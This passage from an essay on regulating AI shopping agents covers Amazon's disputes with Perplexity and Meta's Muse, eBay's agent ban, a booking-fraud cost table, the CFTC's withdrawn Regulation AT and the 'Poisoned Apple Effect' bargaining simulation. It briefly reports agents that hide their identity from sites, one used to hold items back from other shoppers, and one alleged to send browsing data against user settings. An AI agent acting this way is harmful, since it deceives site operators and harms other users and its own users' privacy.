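Other cases give more support to the argument for keeping some agents out. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that users allege Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even after they switched off access to their browsing history. Such addresses can contain search terms, passwords or account numbers. No court has yet ruled on the claim. Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta, dejó de poder* (2026) reports that users of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, could keep items on the resale site The RealReal from other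 shoppers by having Muse repeatedly add them to a basket. The site updated its defences after journalists reported the problem.

Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. SiliconANGLE also suggests that Amazon could be protecting tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue. Amazon also has its own agent to promote, which began answering some searches by default in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

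Both security and self-interest can motivate a site's rules for AI agents. It is fairer to judge a rule by whether the site applies the same conditions to its own agent as to its rivals' agents, and admits any agent that meets them.

Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a line of text identifying its assistant as an AI agent. Amazon wanted that line and could have used it to block the assistant. This gave developers an incentive to conceal their agents, since an agent that identified itself would have gained nothing and one that didn't might have got in. If Amazon promised to admit identified agents that met published security conditions, developers would have a reason to identify their agents.

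Amazon has continued to exclude other companies' AI agents. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse could use those details without seeing them.

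The lawsuit also continues. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the court. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads.

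### eBay's permission clause

eBay already banned robots and other automated tools from its site unless it had given permission. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has named "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" among them, along with any system that tries to place orders without human review. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints both versions. The new wording mostly made an existing ban explicit.

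eBay's ban on third-party AI agents aims to protect human buyers' experience and prevent uncontrolled bots from harming the business, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. But the ban has exceptions, such as OpenAI's agent Operator, which eBay has supported since early 2025, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models*.

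Meta's AI agent Muse could browse eBay's listings until November 2026, when users began to see messages from Muse that eBay had blocked it. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that access was inconsistent on 12 November. eBay would not say whether it had added new limits. Its spokesperson described a "selective" approach and, according to Infobae, said that eBay had restricted some agents for reasons such as unauthorised data collection.

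The clause requiring agents to have eBay's permission lets the company admit agents it can hold responsible. It also lets eBay favour agents whose suppliers pay well or don't compete with it, because the clause sets no criteria for granting permission. Wikipedia's bot policy, by contrast, sets out what operators must show to win approval.

### A strict site and a lax one

Competition between sites might limit such abuses. Infobae reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shopping assistants, and that Target allows these assistants in some cases. A shopper who wants to use an agent can therefore use a site other than Amazon, but being able to switch sites also lets people avoid rules that protect others.

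Suppose two booking sites list the same rooms. The strict site verifies sellers and holds deposits, which adds $4 to the price of each booking. The lax site does neither, and one booking in 50 is a fraud that costs the traveller $150. Each fraud also causes $100 in losses to others, such as the honest hotel whose name the fraudster used.

| Average cost per booking | Strict site | Lax site |
|---|---|---|
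| Checks, paid by the traveller | $4 | $0 |
| Fraud losses to the traveller | $0 | $3 |
| Fraud losses to other people | $0 | $2 |
| Total | $4 | $5 |

Travellers save $1 by choosing the lax site, so the strict site loses them even though its bookings cost $1 less overall.

Travellers would prefer the strict site if fraud on the lax site rose above about one booking in 37. Fraud might rise that far without any new rule, because fraudsters whom the strict site turns away may move to the lax one. But travellers would switch only if they knew about the fraud. At one fraudulent booking in 30, fraud on the lax site costs them an average of $5 per booking. A traveller who believes the rate is one in 100 expects to lose only $1.50, and still chooses the lax site.

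Travellers would also prefer a site that charges for flooding, as in the original booking game. Flooding harms other users of the same site, so a site that stops it offers a better service. Competition gives sites much less reason to adopt rules that protect people who never use the sites.

Agents can also avoid a marketplace's fees, deposits and ranking rules by paying sellers directly through an open network such as x402. Most x402 payments are for a few cents or less, so the network is not yet much of an alternative to Amazon. Blocking an agent from a site may not stop it from finding the site's information elsewhere. When Muse could not read eBay's listings, it sometimes sent users to other websites that had copied them.

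A government can regulate every platform in its territory, but a digital business can move abroad. Hotels, warehouses and local customers can't move as easily, so a government can enforce some rules through them, for example by forbidding local hotels to accept bookings from unregistered agents. This works less well for services such as translation, which a foreign agent can sell and deliver online.

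How easily AI agents can leave a platform also depends on how much its users need it. Shoppers have few good alternatives to a dominant site, so it can enforce its rules even when they serve shoppers badly. At present, a site risks few sales by blocking agents. Infobae reports that Uber completed four rides ordered through outside assistants in the third quarter of 2026. DoorDash handled several hundred such orders, out of 993 million in its latest quarter.

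### Regulation AT

Participants can also influence a rule before it takes effect. In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required many firms that sent automated orders directly to an exchange to register with the CFTC for the first time. They would also have had to test their programs, put limits on their orders, and keep their source code available for the government to inspect without a subpoena.

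The CFTC argued that automated trading had come to dominate futures markets and that a faulty program could disrupt them very quickly. Some firms that ran trading programs were not registered with the CFTC, so it had little direct authority over them. A record of their code would have helped the agency reconstruct what went wrong.

Trading firms objected most strongly to the rule on source code. A subpoena gives a firm a chance to challenge the government's demand in court, and a leak could make a trading strategy worthless. Firms and exchanges also argued that the requirements were too detailed, duplicated existing controls and would cost too much, especially for smaller traders.

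In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. New registration would apply only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and the commissioners would have to approve each demand for source code. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, still objected that the approval requirement gave firms less protection than a subpoena. He took charge of the CFTC in 2017, and the proposal went no further. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 under his successor, Heath Tarbert.

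The CFTC replaced it with three broad principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions caused by electronic trading, must apply controls to orders, and must report significant disruptions. Exchanges know their own systems better than the CFTC does, and they can update their controls faster than it can rewrite a regulation. But they earn fees from the traders they are meant to restrain.

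Some of the industry's objections were strong, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the industry got its way at the public's expense. However, the CFTC could have kept the register of traders and dropped the demand for access to their code. A government that wants to register AI agents would probably meet less resistance if it did not also demand their models and prompts.

### A model that nobody uses

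Even a rule-maker with good intentions and full authority has to predict how people will respond to the rules, including by changing the tools they use. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates a regulator whose choice of rules depends on which AI models are available, so someone can benefit from releasing a model that nobody ends up using.

In the main example, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to bargain for them over a sum of money that shrinks with delay. The regulator chooses from eight sets of rules, which differ in whether each side knows how patient the other is, whether the agents may exchange messages, and whether the bargaining has a fixed end. The regulator wants the fairest result, where a perfect score is 1.

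At first there are four models, and the fairest rules let the agents exchange messages but keep their patience private. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can also use.

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Who uses the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 | – |
| After the release, old rules | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Alice |
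| After the release, new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 | nobody |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model and Bob would lose a fifth of his payoff. The regulator therefore switches to rules that ban messages and reveal how patient each side is. Both sides then prefer older models, but Alice is still better off than before the release and Bob is worse off.

Changing the rules was still the right response to the release, because Bob would have got only 0.40 under the old rules. Alice would have gained 0.02 without the change, so it accounts for only about a third of her total gain of 0.03. Keeping the new model out of the market would have avoided the problem, but the regulator did not have that option in the simulation.

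Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such games, covering bargaining, trade and persuasion. Making a new model available often helped one side and harmed the other. In about a third of those games, neither side used the new model. When the regulator kept its old rules after a new model appeared, its measure of success fell in roughly 40% of cases. New models often improved results for a regulator that wanted efficiency, but frequently worsened them for one that wanted fairness.

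The simulation shows that such manipulation is possible, but not that any company has tried it. The researchers added the models themselves, and releasing one cost nothing. A real company would have to pay for the release and correctly predict how the regulator and its rival would respond. The 13 models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were also old by 2026 standards.

The fairness score has a flaw too. Bargaining that ends without a deal counts as perfectly fair, because both sides get nothing. A regulator that maximised this score could prefer rules under which deals fail.

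The payoffs are also estimates from a statistical model. The formula published by Shapira and colleagues adds one number for the rules and another for the pair of AI models. Under this formula, Alice and Bob would choose the same models whatever the rules, because changing the rules would add the same amount to all of a player's payoffs and leave the best choice unchanged. In the example, their choices change with the rules, so the calculation must have included something the formula leaves out.

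### Common standards

A common legal standard would make both booking sites carry out the checks, so travellers could no longer save $1 by exposing other people to fraud. The law could instead make each site compensate everyone who loses money to fraud. The lax site would then have to charge an average of $5 more per booking to cover its losses, so travellers would choose the strict site at $4. Unlike a common standard, compensation would let each site look for a cheaper way to prevent fraud than these checks.

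A standard for shopping agents could place duties on both agents and platforms. Agents would have to identify themselves and protect login details. Platforms would have to publish their conditions, apply them to their own agents and admit any agent that met them, but could still charge for the costs that agents impose. Large platforms and AI companies would probably have the most influence over the standard, because they have the most staff to send to the meetings where it is written. A government could reduce that influence by paying for consumer groups and smaller sellers to take part.

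### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private companies to achieve them. For booking agents, the government might set a maximum fraud rate. Each firm supplying agents would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules, inspect the firm and enforce compliance. The firm could switch to another regulator that achieved the same result at lower cost. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

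Private regulators would have a commercial reason to hire experts and develop better tests, which would address the rule-maker's lack of knowledge. They could also work in several countries if each government licensed them.

Firms might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage-backed investments paid agencies to rate those investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Suppose a private regulator earns an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by at least ten percentage points. The government therefore has to measure results well enough to make the threat of losing the licence believable. Fraud would be easier to measure than people's continued influence over the economy.

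### Scheduled revision

Reviewing each rule on a fixed date would reduce the harm that Shapira and colleagues found when rules stay the same. It would also make those who benefit from an old rule defend it again. Having rules expire unless the rule-maker renews them would put more pressure on those who benefit, but it would also give opponents of a useful rule a regular chance to end it by delaying its renewal.

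Reviewing the rules every few years would be too slow for markets where new models appear every few months. More frequent reviews would shorten the time people like Bob spend under outdated rules, but firms would have to pay to adapt to each change. A rule-maker could reduce that cost by holding brief regular reviews and an extra one when prices, complaints or failed deals moved beyond limits it had set in advance.

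Reviews do not prevent the Poisoned Apple effect, because the regulator's response is part of what Alice exploits. Waiting to see whether anyone used the new model would not help, since Alice would use it until the rules changed. The regulator would do better to test a new model under both the old rules and the possible replacements before allowing it into the market. In Alice's case, this test would have shown that Bob lost under either set of rules.
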